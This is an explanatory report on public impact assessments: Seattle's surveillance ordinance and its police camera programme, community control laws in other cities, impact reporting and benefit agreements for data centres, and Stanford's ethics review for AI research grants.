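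## Surveillance impact reports, from first draft to council vote

Seattle's working group exists because of a surveillance technology law the city passed in 2017. More than 20 US cities and counties have adopted similar laws since 2016, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began promoting a model bill called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. Under the model bill, the assessment goes to the city council for a public vote, whereas San José's AI Review usually ends with a decision by officials.

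### The model bill and its local versions

Under the bill Southerland describes in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, a police department that wants a new tool has to publish two documents. The surveillance impact report explains how the tool works, how the department will use it, how it could affect people's civil rights, and what the department will do to limit those effects. The use policy sets binding rules on what officers may use the tool for, how long they may keep the data, and who else may see it.

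The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no community will suffer a disparate impact. The last condition is hard to meet if read literally, because cameras in a high-crime area will nearly always record some groups more than others. But the council itself judges whether the conditions are met, so a majority that wants the cameras can declare that they are.

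Tools already in use need approval too. If the council has not approved a tool within 180 days of receiving the documents, the department must stop using it until the council acts. The department also reports every year on how it used each approved tool, what complaints it received and whether the tool had discriminatory effects. After a public hearing, the council can change the rules or stop the department from using the tool.

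The model bill lets private individuals sue over violations. A court could order the city to stop, compel an official to carry out a duty, or exclude evidence that the police gathered unlawfully. Breaking the law would also be a crime. Cities adapt the bill to local circumstances, so a resident considering a lawsuit has to check whether their city kept the right to sue.

Cities also differ in who examines a proposal before the vote. Southerland counted only four with an independent advisory body: Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), an unsigned briefing that urges Portland, Oregon, to adopt such a law, adds Davis.

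| Place | Who reviews a proposal before the vote | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | A community working group, which writes its own civil liberties assessment | City council |
| Oakland | The Privacy Advisory Commission, which makes a recommendation | City council |
| San Francisco | A citizens' commission | Board of Supervisors |
| Berkeley | A citizens' commission | City council |
| Davis | The police commission, though the ordinance did not require this in January 2022 | City council |
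| San Diego (as planned in January 2022) | A privacy advisory commission | City council |
| Santa Clara County | No advisory body | The county's elected board |
| Nashville | No advisory body | City council, for certain technologies |
| New York City | No advisory body | Nobody; the police only have to publish information |

In New York, the campaign groups that pushed for the law have taken on enforcing it. They must use their own staff and money, and the council does not have to ask for their opinion.

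The bill's definition of surveillance technology includes software that can analyse information about the behaviour of a specific person or group. The benefits department's fraud ranking might therefore qualify, although an exemption for city technology that isn't designed for surveillance would probably exclude it.

### Seattle's procedure

Seattle had already tried a weaker law. In 2012, residents learned that the police had acquired two camera drones, a network of 30 waterfront cameras and a wireless network that could track phones without telling the public. The council responded in 2013 with an ordinance requiring its approval for such purchases. Several months later, a local activist found that the police had not submitted anything. In 2016, reporters revealed that the police had secretly acquired Geofeedia, software for monitoring social media posts and locating the people who wrote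 them. The city's chief technology officer agreed that this might have broken the 2013 law.

The 2017 ordinance covers more types of technology and gives the public a larger role. A new technology goes through these steps:

1. **Screening.** City staff decide whether the technology meets the legal definition of surveillance. The chief technology officer must publish a list of everything they reviewed each quarter, with reasons, according to the City of Seattle's *CTO Quarterly Determination Reports*.
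2. **Privacy assessment.** The department that wants the technology writes down how it will handle personal information.
3. **Racial equity questions.** The department examines how the technology could affect racial equity, and how it will reduce any unequal effects.
4. **Public comment.** Residents send in their views, which the city attaches to the report.
5. **Civil liberties assessment.** The Community Surveillance Working Group writes its own analysis of the risks.
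6. **Council vote.** The council approves the report by passing an ordinance.
7. **Yearly equity report.** By 15 September each year, the chief technology officer reports on whether surveillance affects some communities disproportionately. The report must include the working group's recommendations and explain any disagreement with them.

The working group can't block a proposal. It also has less control over the yearly report than the ACLU intended, because a city official writes the report, while the ACLU's model bill assigns it to the community committee.

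After approval, the city's Office of Inspector General reviews how the police use each technology, and the Seattle City Auditor does the same for other departments. The inspector's yearly review covers patterns of use, data sharing, data security and effects on civil liberties, among other things (Seattle Office of Inspector General).

Departments can change what an approved technology is for, or how they may use it, through a material update. An update needs a new ordinance, but the department doesn't have to repeat the whole process, and the working group doesn't have to write a new assessment.

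### Seven years for 28 technologies

When the law took effect in September 2017, the city had to review the surveillance technologies it already had as well as any new ones. It listed 28 and did not finish reviewing them until 2024, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025). That averages about four a year. The ACLU's 180-day limit might not have helped much, because the 180 days start only when a department submits its documents.

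In September 2024, the city cut the list from 28 technologies to 12. Departments had retired some of the technologies, and officials had also reorganised the list and reapplied the city's criteria. The yearly report covers the technologies on the list, and the 2025 edition also has initial information on two newer ones, the police's street cameras and crime centre software. Similarly, San Francisco identified more than 180 technologies, but dozens turned out not to fall under its ordinance. A city that tests its definition on its own equipment before passing the law could save its staff a lot of unnecessary work.

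By September 2025, the council had also passed five material updates, all for police technology:

| Technology | First approval | Update | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared video from helicopters | May 2021 | March 2023 | 22 months |
| Licence plate readers | April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 months |
| Tracking devices | February 2023 | June 2025 | 28 months |
| Street cameras | October 2024 | September 2025 | 11 months |
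| Crime centre software | October 2024 | September 2025 | 11 months |

An update can authorise much wider use of a technology than the original approval did. The update for licence plate readers let the police expand from 11 vehicles to 360.

The yearly equity report is meant to show whether technologies like these burden some groups more than others, but departments are struggling to collect the data. They lack staff, and many of the tools don't record the relevant information. For example, the police track each deployment of Callyo, software that disguises phone numbers and records calls, but not the characteristics of the suspects. For the license plate readers used in parking enforcement, the department reports only that the technology does not identify a driver's race. This doesn't show that groups are treated equally, because the effects also depend on which streets officers patrol.

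The transport department made more effort, comparing the density of its 362 traffic cameras across neighbourhoods, which the city ranks by race, income and health. Coverage on main roads and frequent bus routes was higher in disadvantaged areas. The department pointed out that more cameras let staff respond to more crashes but also put more people under observation, and that outsiders can record the footage.

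City staff nevertheless concluded that the ordinance contributes to Seattle's racial justice goals. They also wanted the council to reconsider it and suggested studying the ACLU's model, which they thought had clearer definitions and spread the work across more offices.

### The cameras and the crime centre

In 2024, the Seattle police proposed a two-year trial of street cameras and a Real Time Crime Center, where analysts combine live video with other police data. The aim was to reduce gun violence, human trafficking and persistent serious crime. The software can also search footage for objects and clothing, but facial recognition is prohibited.

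The procedure drew strong objections. The public comments filled 282 pages, and council member Alexis Mercedes Rinck later noted that most were distrustful. The city's Office for Civil Rights also objected. In its assessment, a majority of the working group opposed any trial of the two technologies as the police had described them. The group was concerned about privacy, the right to protest and the over-policing of minority neighbourhoods, and called object recognition a "slippery slope". The council approved both technologies on 8 October 2024.

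The crime centre opened on 20 May 2025. Less than three months later, mayor Bruce Harrell asked for cameras in three more areas: around the stadiums, near Garfield High School and in the Capitol Hill nightlife district (Sundberg, 2025, *Harrell Pushes to Expand Recently Passed Surveillance Camera Pilot Program*). They would cost $1.025 million to buy and install and $95,000 a year to run. The police would also be able to watch and record footage from the transport department's traffic cameras.

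Because this was a material update, the working group did not have to assess it. The city briefly took comments online and did little to advertise the comment period. Sundberg found that the city had not yet published an analysis of how the expansion would affect civil liberties. The Community Police Commission and the Office for Civil Rights raised concerns, and on 7 September the police chief sent the council a memo about safeguards. The council passed the expansion two days later, when the crime centre had been open for 16 weeks.

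Nobody could have known by then whether the trial was working. The city had chosen University of Pennsylvania researchers to evaluate it, but their $300,000 contract was still unsigned in August. The police told the council that the centre had assisted in more than 90 violent crime investigations. René Peters, a former co-chair of the working group, objected that the original goal was to reduce serious crime, which a count of investigations could not measure. He concluded that the city had never honestly intended to base an expansion on results.

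Peters had opposed the trial, and the city may have had another motive, such as having cameras at the stadiums before the 2026 World Cup. But his point about the measure is correct. A council that wants a trial to inform its next decision can use the first ordinance to bar any expansion before an independent evaluation and to require a new assessment for any new location.

### A pause, an audit and an expansion

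Katie Wilson, who had campaigned against surveillance, became mayor in January 2026. On 19 March, she paused the expansion and asked the Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school, to audit the programme. The cameras in the first three areas stayed on. The city also installed 26 cameras around the stadiums but planned to use them only if there was a "credible threat". At the same time, the police switched off about 400 licence plate readers to comply with a new state law that bans them around schools, courthouses, places of worship and food banks.

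The pause led to a dispute about what the council's approval meant. Bob Kettle, who chairs its public safety committee, wrote to Mayor Wilson that the pause was inconsistent with the ordinances that created the programme (Seattle City Council's *Councilmember Kettle criticizes CCTV camera 'pause' as unjustified* (2026)). Wilson treated the approval as permission to install cameras that she could choose not to use. A council can avoid this argument by stating in the ordinance whether the mayor may suspend a technology. In June, Wilson turned on the stadium cameras for the World Cup, citing a credible threat that she did not describe.

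The auditor, the Policing Project, had awkward ties to Seattle's police chief and to Axon, which supplies the city's cameras. PubliCola's *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (2026) reports that the chief, Shon Barnes, was on the group's advisory board until days after the mayor announced the audit. He said that he had never attended a meeting and that board members had no influence on research. From 2019 to 2022, Axon had also paid the group to staff an ethics board that advised the company on AI. The group gave up that work after Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers.

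The city released the audit on 9 November. It is 77 pages long, cost about $233,000 and contains 19 recommendations, according to Nash (2026), in *Wilson Restarts Police Camera Expansion*. The auditors did not recommend for or against expansion. They saw a solid foundation but significant gaps in the rules, several of which Barnett (2026), in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*, describes:

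- The police said they deleted most footage after five days, but no written policy required this. They could have extended the period to 30 days without changing any policy.
- They kept footage from investigations indefinitely, which left more for federal agencies to demand.
- Official policy allowed them to use the centre for "serious and violent" crimes, but in practice they included misdemeanours of all kinds.
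- Procedures for the centre's daily work were still in draft.

A surveillance impact report should settle these basic matters before the vote. By then, the council had approved the technology twice and the centre had been open for almost 18 months. The auditors also recommended rules for using the cameras at protests, which the working group had raised as a risk in 2024.

They described the evidence that such systems prevent or solve crime as "thin". The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) had examined 220,000 responses to emergency calls and found that officers were three times more likely to make an arrest when they worked with the centre's analysts. But the police counted any action by an analyst as support, even checking one camera and finding nothing useful. Analysts may also be more likely to help when there is a suspect to look for, and such cases would lead to more arrests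 even without cameras.

The homicide figures have the same problem. After the audit, interim police chief Andre Sayles said the centre had helped solve 17 homicides, according to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026). The department's statistics, which the auditors quoted, show that the centre assisted in 17 cases in 2025 and that police closed 10 of them.

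On 10 November, the day after the audit came out, Wilson restarted the expansion. The city reconnected the stadium cameras and planned to install the others over the next four to six months. Carrying out the recommendations would take up to six months, so some cameras could be running before the new rules existed. Wilson defended the decision by saying the audit had not revealed any really big gaps that made her worry about misuse in the meantime.

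The audit can't fully support that conclusion because, as Sundberg (2026) points out in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*, the auditors did not analyse cybersecurity. In March, Wilson had said she would probably go ahead if they found the data totally secure. Opponents who toured the centre that summer had raised this issue. One of them, a software engineer, told Carolyn Bick of the Northwest Asian Weekly that Axon's cloud software controls access to the footage, even footage on the city's own servers. He feared that Axon, or somebody who hacked it, could take footage without the city's knowledge.

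Wilson accepted many of the recommendations but not the most ambitious one, which would have required police to get a warrant before searching old footage to track a person's movements. The rule would have made exceptions for emergencies, and officers could still have checked the cameras at a crime scene without a warrant. *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help* (Barnett, 2026) reports that Wilson said the police don't track people this way, and that a police spokesman agreed. Barnett's earlier article on the audit describes officers at the centre doing so. If Wilson is right, a warrant rule would barely affect police work now and would still protect residents if the software made tracking easier.

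Some of Wilson's other commitments repeated earlier police promises. The police had promised a public dashboard in 2024 and a single surveillance policy in 2025, and had finished neither. She also promised to shut the cameras down for at least 60 days if the city received a demand for footage that it could not legally refuse. This would limit what the police collected afterwards but not protect footage they had already handed over.

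The city is also setting up an advisory group to write rules on private cameras, protests and the choice of future locations. Council member Eddie Lin thought the mayor should have waited for the University of Pennsylvania's evaluation, due in early 2027. "We were supposed to be getting these reports before we expanded further," he said.

### Rejections, lawsuits and shelved plans elsewhere

Like Seattle's council, other local governments tend to approve what the police ask for. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* covers the seven Californian cities and counties that had surveillance ordinances by 6 January 2022. Their elected bodies had permanently rejected one proposal and sent several back for more analysis or changes to the rules. None had ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had.

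The briefing doesn't give a total number of proposals, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Santa Clara County had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six places averaged about 10 policies each. That makes about 190, so the one rejection would be about half a percent of proposals. The bans on city use of facial recognition in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley aren't counted as rejections, because no department had proposed using it. Those bans are probably the strongest limits any of the seven places imposed.

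The author appears to be an advocate of these laws. The briefing relies on an analysis by Secure Justice, a group that supports them, and argues throughout that Portland should follow California. The low number of rejections helped that argument, even though an advocate might be expected to emphasise rejections, because the author had to convince a city government that the law would not get in its way. The briefing does not identify the proposals, so a reader can't easily check the number.

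The same aim may explain the choice of testimonials. An Oakland transport manager writes that the process helped his department's proposals "sail through the City Council with unanimous votes". The police chief of Davis reports that his city's council approved most of what his department wanted. Both meant this as praise, but a critic could cite the same statements as evidence that the councils were not scrutinising the proposals.

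Seattle's council acted similarly after the Californian count ended, passing all five material updates between March 2023 and September 2025.

The briefing lists three legal actions under the Californian laws between June 2016 and January 2022. It does not give their results, and it presents the low number as a sign that the laws are practical. The number could also be low because residents did not know about violations or could not afford a lawyer.

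People can also sue over surveillance without such a law. San Francisco paid Denise Green $495,000 after a plate reader misread one digit of her number plate and seven officers pointed guns at her. A federal appeals court found that Baltimore's programme for filming the city from an aeroplane violated the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

Some plans stall before a final vote, and a count of rejections would not include these delays. In Nashville, the approval requirement gave immigrant rights groups, racial justice campaigners and the police oversight board a chance to contest a proposal for licence plate readers. According to the press reports that Southerland cites, the council shelved the bill in April 2021 after a fierce debate. The proposal was back by September, when the council deferred the vote.

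Other projects ended because of public outcry. Seattle's police gave up their two drones before the city had any surveillance ordinance, and New York's police withdrew a robot dog in 2021 after videos of it spread online. As with San José's street cameras, publicity seems to have mattered more than any formal assessment.

### Rubber stamp or early warning

Councils rarely refuse approval, and critics take this as proof that the procedure is a rubber stamp. They argue that it is worse than having none, because the police can answer any complaint by pointing to the council's approval. Southerland, who wants to abolish police surveillance, accepts much of this criticism. He found little evidence that the laws had been central to stopping any technology, apart from outright bans. He still thinks campaigners should use them, because they force the police to disclose information and give opponents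 an occasion to organise.

Supporters reply that the important changes happen before the vote. A department that knows it will face questions may drop its weakest ideas and tighten its rules, so the council sees only proposals it can accept. According to the Californian briefing, several rounds of amendments are usual. Oakland's chief privacy officer believed the process had made staff think about the effects of a technology before using it.

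Seattle is some evidence for this. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), in 2023 a council committee required the police to analyse the equity effects of several tools and keep audit logs, and it banned weapons on remotely operated vehicles. But it declined to require a warrant before officers extract data from a phone or computer. The mayor's response to the 2026 audit similarly included better record-keeping but no warrant rule.

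The supporters' explanation is plausible for proposals that a department never submits, but a voting record can't confirm it. The model bill requires councils to publish how many requests they approve, reject and modify, but those counts omit requests that departments abandon beforehand. Seattle's quarterly screening lists could help identify these, because a department may have dropped a technology that staff classified as surveillance but that never reached the council. A city could go further by publishing the first draft of each report with the final version and recording why departments withdrew their proposals.

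The rubber-stamp reading fits the Seattle cameras better. The working group clearly warned the council, the council approved the trial anyway, and the expansion did not go through a second assessment. The longest interruption came from a newly elected mayor, and the licence plate readers were switched off because of a state law. One campaigner told Bick, "Nobody knows what was in the surveillance impact report". That is an exaggeration, since Rinck had quoted from the reports in committee, but her colleagues were free to ignore them.

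## Impact reports for AI data centres

Councils also vote on the data centres where AI runs. A data centre may serve customers anywhere in the world, but most of its side effects are local. Neighbours hear the cooling equipment, breathe the exhaust when backup generators run, and share water and electricity systems with the site. The local government either collects tax from the site or agrees to waive it. A report on a data centre covers these effects, much like the environmental reviews on which algorithmic assessments were modelled. It usually leaves out what customers do with the AI.

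In the Caltech report *A Question of Fit*, Kassir (2026) argues that much of the public first met data centre proposals with questions rather than hostility. Developers under pressure to build quickly often answered with nondisclosure agreements, hidden ownership and fast approvals, and residents became suspicious.

Local governments have responded quickly to data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local officials published in September 2026, examines 42 local measures, 33 of them from 2026. Fourteen are moratoria, which pause new projects while officials write rules, and 23 are zoning ordinances. The usual concerns are noise, water and household electricity bills. The collection isn't exhaustive, so it can't show what share of local governments have acted.

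### What a developer has to file

Many places allow data centres on industrial land "by right", so a developer whose plans meet the existing standards may need little or no further permission. Officials then have few opportunities to demand an impact report. Newer ordinances often require a conditional use permit instead. Residents can speak at a public hearing, and the council can attach conditions to the permit, including regular reports after the centre opens. Some local rules require officials to approve the permit if reasonable conditions would substantially reduce the harm. Officials in those places use impact studies mainly to choose the conditions.

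Linn County, Iowa, created a separate zoning district for large data centres in early 2026. It covers those with an electrical capacity of more than 20 megawatts or that use more than 50 gallons of cooling water a minute, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center zoning ordinance heading to Linn County supervisors*. The developer must submit an independent study showing "sufficient reliable water supply to meet all projected water demands", as The Gazette quotes the ordinance.

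The table shows the main filings in the January draft of Linn County's *Chapter 107 Unified Development Code (UDC) Text Amendments* (2026). Before adopting it, the county added requirements for a lighting plan, a waste plan and a developer-led public meeting, so applicants should check the final text.

| Subject | Before approval or construction | After the centre opens |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A study of sources, expected demand and cooling technology | Monitoring and reports, as often as a water use agreement requires |
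| Electricity | The power company's written confirmation that it can supply the maximum load | No regular report |
| Noise | An evaluation before construction | A test once the whole campus is complete, then every five years |
| Air | A backup power plan covering generators, fuel and emission controls | No regular report |
| Jobs and money | An approximate number of employees and an economic development agreement | Whatever the agreement requires |

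Under the draft noise rule, a campus like the one Google wants to build near the town of Palo, in Linn County, could run for about three years before its first compulsory noise test. Google plans to start operating within two years but to finish all six data centre buildings only in 2031. The draft also limits noise to 55 decibels at homes on neighbouring residential land but 65 at homes on other neighbouring land, which in a rural county would include many farmhouses.

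Other places have narrower rules. Chandler, Arizona, has one of the country's oldest data centre ordinances, which requires noise studies and public notice of construction timelines, according to Jordan and Stoll's *Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers* (2025). The City of St. Louis' *Armory Innovation Data Center Project Conditional Use Permit Provisions* (2026) require the owner of that one project to submit an independent noise report every year. In May 2026, the City of Tucson (2026) proposed requiring an independent noise study with each application and yearly monitoring afterwards.

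Campaigners want data centres to report much more. The AI Now Institute's *Post-Approval Transparency Measures* recommends monthly reports on water and electricity, and yearly figures on noise, jobs, wages and tax incentives. It would let local governments revoke the permit of a centre that broke its conditions. The institute's *Pre-Approval Transparency Mechanisms* would also make applicants name every company involved, including shell companies and financers. These are proposals, so a resident who wants monthly figures has to check whether a local ordinance, permit or contract requires them.

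### Checking a 100-megawatt claim

Suppose a developer applies to build a 100-megawatt data centre and expects it to run at 80% of that load on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the centre would use 100 × 0.8 × 8,760 = 700,800 megawatt-hours, or about 700 gigawatt-hours. If a US home uses 10.5 megawatt-hours a year, the centre would use as much electricity as about 67,000 homes.

The answer depends heavily on what "100 megawatts" means. If it covers only the computers, and cooling and other equipment add another 25%, the site would use 876 gigawatt-hours, as much as about 83,000 homes. The report should therefore state the load for the whole site. To check the forecast later, the council would need:

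- the electricity the site used each month, in megawatt-hours, including any it generated itself
- the highest load in each month, because the power company has to build for the peak
- the share of the planned buildings and computers in operation
- the water taken from each source each month, and how much the site returned
- the hours each backup generator ran, and why

Without the third figure, the council could easily misread the first. If the centre used 350 gigawatt-hours in its first year, the developer might have overestimated demand, or half the site might still be empty. If half the site is empty, the neighbours should expect consumption to double.

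Water use varies even more between projects. Google expects its campus near Palo to use 10 to 14 million gallons a day, according to KCRR's *Google Answers Residents' Questions About Proposed Palo Data Center*. That is at least 500 times the 20,000 gallons a day that a benefits agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, allows the developers there. Differences in size and cooling systems both help explain gaps like this. Since a system that saves water may need more electricity, a council that sees only one of the two figures could miss an increase in the other.

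Councils rarely get such figures in a form they can compare. When the Federation of American Scientists interviewed officials, water utility staff and community advocates, the most consistent complaint from utilities and environmental advocates was that data centres have no standard reporting for each site. Utilities and residents therefore can't check actual use against what the developer promised in its application.

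Closure plans are even harder to judge. Several interviewees knew of no data centre that had shut down or been formally decommissioned, so nobody has tested most of the rules on who clears the site and who pays. One official advised approving the closure plan at the same time as the data centre. The guide doesn't identify the interviewees, so their complaints show what practitioners struggle with but not how common each problem is.

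Officials may lack the power to act on the figures they receive, even when the figures are good. Linn County can demand water data, but Inside Climate News' *Facing Its Third Data Center* explains that the state's Department of Natural Resources issues the water permits and penalises violations, though the department confirmed that it would use the county's data. Another state body handles electricity rates.

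### Benefit agreements

An impact report estimates what a data centre will do. If it predicts 20,000 gallons of water a day and the centre uses 40,000, the forecast was wrong, but the developer may not have broken any rule. A community benefits agreement is a contract, so if the developer agrees in it to use no more than 20,000 gallons a day, the other party can enforce that limit.

| | Impact report | Benefits agreement |
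|---|---|---|
| Content | Estimates of the effects | Payments, limits and other promises |
| Author | The developer or a consultant | The developer and the local government, or a community group |
| If a figure proves wrong | Often nothing, unless the permit made it a condition | Time to fix the problem, then usually damages or the loss of a tax break |
| Public access | Usually before the hearing | Often only through a records request |

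The Federation of American Scientists compared ten agreements, most of which it had to obtain through records requests. Nine covered taxes and eight covered payments to the community, but only six mentioned water and only five mentioned noise. Even Lancaster's agreement, the only one written mainly around community benefits, sets no decibel limit and lets the city complain about noise only once every two years.

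A large community payment can also distract from a larger tax concession. In Cedar Rapids, the biggest city in Linn County, a developer will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of its project. The city will rebate 70% of the project's property tax for 20 years, an estimated $529 million. The payment is only about 3% of the rebate, though the city may still gain overall because it keeps the other 30% of the tax.

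Agreements can also bind the council. In Frederick County, Maryland, the developer promised more than $110 million and a noise limit of 55 decibels where zoning allows 70. In return, the county agreed that it would breach the contract if it later passed rules that restrict the project. In DeKalb, Illinois, the agreement treats building plans as confidential and lets the developer redact documents before the city releases them.

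A council needs the impact report before it negotiates, because it can't set a sensible water limit or judge a payment without an estimate of the data centre's effects. Officials told the Federation of American Scientists that an agreement should supplement an ordinance, not replace it, and Linn County requires both.

### Pine Island and Hermantown

In October 2026, two Minnesota towns reached opposite results on Google data centres within three days.

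Pine Island has about 3,700 residents. Its environmental review covered up to 3 million square feet of "general light industrial" or "technology center" development, according to *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases* from the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a non-profit. Residents said they learned that Google was behind the project only after the council had approved the study. The Center sued because the review left out basic facts such as the project's size and its expected use of water and energy.

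On 22 May, the Goodhue County District Court (2026) temporarily barred the developer, Ryan Companies, from starting construction. The judge found that the Center might win and that construction would make its challenge pointless, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*.

MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026) describes the settlement that the council approved on 28 October. Google and Ryan must provide a detailed analysis of water, energy, noise and light under the supervision of the state's pollution agency. They cannot build until both the agency and the city approve a plan to reduce the effects. The lawsuit has delayed the project and may change it, but has not ended it, because the city's earlier approvals remain valid.

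The poor review had no consequences until a court intervened. The same happened in Faribault, Minnesota, where an appeals court found that the city had not adequately studied air pollution, noise or greenhouse gases, according to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, which brought the case. *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that a California judge overturned Imperial County's approval of a data centre because officials had illegally shielded it from environmental review. All three cases rest on state law, so the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the federal act did not settle them.

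On 26 October, protesters in Hermantown, near Duluth, chanted for two hours and the council postponed its vote on a Google data centre. Four days later, the council admitted 85 people, heard four hours of comments, mostly against the project, and unanimously approved the project shortly before midnight. MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026) reports that some residents had waited outside in the cold for hours to speak for three minutes.

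Google had already cut the project from four buildings to three, limited their height to 33 feet, agreed to monitor private wells and dropped a request for up to $80 million in tax breaks. It had also accepted a $210 million agreement to pay for clearing the site if the project fails. One supporter took these changes as proof that Google and the council had listened. Richard Hilton, an opponent, told the council, "You've changed as little as possible to legally say that you listened."

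Months of opposition probably helped win the concessions, though the hearing changed nothing that night. Three lawsuits are pending, including one over the environmental review.

### Delay, secrecy and lost revenue

Developers object first to the delay. Ryan estimated that the halt in Pine Island could cost it $5 million or more. That is about half a percent of the $1 billion project, but the estimate dates from May and the halt lasted more than five months. Developers also argue that they can't give precise figures early on. After the Faribault ruling, MPR News' *Data centers in Minnesota* (2026) reported the defence that the review used estimates and ranges because the design was still preliminary. This is fair for a first application, and a council can accept a range if the permit makes the upper figure a binding limit.

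The trade secrets argument is weaker. Corridor Business Journal's *Second and third readings of Linn County data center ordinance rescheduled* reports companies' fear that competitors could work out a building's design from its water use. Detailed readings might reveal that, but Google gave the Palo campus's expected daily water use at a public meeting. Linn County makes applicants justify each claim of secrecy under Iowa's open records law.

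For a small town, the strongest argument is the revenue it could lose. Pine Island expected tens of millions of dollars in new property tax and a $25 million school fund over 20 years. Hermantown expects about $3 million a year. Long-term jobs are a smaller part of the case, since several of the agreements the Federation of American Scientists examined mention only 50 to 200. Supportive officials also feel they are arguing against rumours. One told the Federation that most of the work was now "trying to establish a common understanding of facts", which is a reason to commission an independent report.

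Strict rules may drive developers elsewhere, as Linn County's officials admit. Charlie Nichols, the planning director, called the ordinance "buildable", according to Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center ordinance gets final approval*. County supervisor Brandy Meisheid said that if developers found the price too high, "they don't have to come". But councils have some bargaining power because developers want to open quickly. Kassir warns that councils lose much of this power once they approve a project, so they should set their reporting requirements first.

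A developer may be able to avoid a strict ordinance without moving far. Linn County wrote its rules partly because of Google's plans near Palo, but they apply only outside city limits. *Linn County considers exception for Google* (Billingham, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the county had imposed a moratorium and was discussing an exception for Google, while Palo had passed its own ordinance and could annex the site. In October, KCRR reported that construction could begin in 2027 if Palo's city council approved the project.

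## Assessments required by research funders and data holders

A research funder loses much of its bargaining power once it pays out a grant, just as a council does once it approves a data centre. Before paying, the funder can withhold the money until researchers explain how their project might harm people and what they will do about it. An organisation with valuable data, such as a health service, can withhold access in the same way. Neither needs a new law, because applicants accept the condition when they apply.

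The timing is also better than in most city assessments. A grant applicant may not have collected any data yet, whereas a benefits department usually assesses an existing product.

### Stanford's review, step by step

The best-documented example is at Stanford University, where the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) funds AI research by the university's staff. In 2020, Stanford researchers persuaded HAI to withhold grants until applicants had completed an ethics and society review.

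The group wanted to close a gap in research ethics. Institutional review boards at US universities protect the people who take part in studies. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, federal rules say these boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A researcher who trains a fraud-ranking model on anonymous old records may therefore not need a board's approval, even if a benefits office later uses the model on thousands of families.

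Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the review works:

1. Applicants attach a statement to their grant proposal, usually about a page for a small grant. It covers risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and what the team will do about them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on their merits and passes on only those it would like to fund.
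3. At least two professors read each of these, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments for the applicants and privately score their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It decides which can go ahead and which applicants have to respond first.
5. Those applicants reply in writing and may promise changes. The panel's chairs handle the exchange, so the readers can stay anonymous and don't have to argue with their colleagues.
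6. The panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

The exchange takes one to two weeks. According to the instructions in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the panel only advises, and HAI's leadership decides if the panel and the applicants can't agree. The panel is independent of the research team but not of the university, and in its first year it had no members from the communities that the research might affect.

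The instructions suggest dealing with each risk in three parts. A team that wants to develop a fraud-ranking model might write something like this:

| Part | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | What could go wrong once the research leaves the lab | A benefits department could use the model and investigate honest single parents far more often than other claimants |
| Principle | What researchers in the field should do about such risks | Test a model on the groups it could harm before publishing it |
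| Design commitment | What this team will do | Publish the false-alarm rate for single parents in the same article as the model |

The last two parts are a response to early statements in which applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Other applicants wrote about risks that are the institutional review board's responsibility, such as a robotic device injuring volunteers in the laboratory. The instructions now tell applicants to leave those risks out.

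### What three teams promised

One of the larger projects involved AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whose data the team would collect, whether schools could use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether the software might neglect the pupils most likely to drop out. This could happen if the team rewarded the software for keeping pupils engaged, since the easiest way to score well would be to concentrate on those who would have stayed anyway. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups and work with experts in educational equity, and the panel accepted this.

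Another team wanted to develop a noninvasive way to measure stress at work. In its first statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers and governments could misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team concentrated on protecting its data and didn't address what might happen after somebody commercialised the technology. The researchers eventually agreed to explain the privacy features of their design, and why those features matter, in every paper from the project.

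A third team planned to analyse satellite-style images for environmental purposes. It argued that authoritarian states could already build such models for surveillance, and promised to work only on sustainability. The panel objected that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, but let the project go ahead without requiring the team to reply.

An outsider could check the promise about the tutors by looking at the finished product. The other two promises are weaker because they bind only the researchers. An employer who buys a stress sensor doesn't have to follow the advice in a paper about it, and a government can use a published model for purposes its developers reject. Once research is public, a funder has little control over such uses, so it may have to decide beforehand whether the team should publish the model.

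### The first-year evaluation

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

The team then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and got answers from 23 projects. Researchers who worked for neither the panel nor the funding programme also interviewed 16 people from 15 projects. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), published in the journal PNAS, presents the results. Of the survey respondents, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to go through it again.

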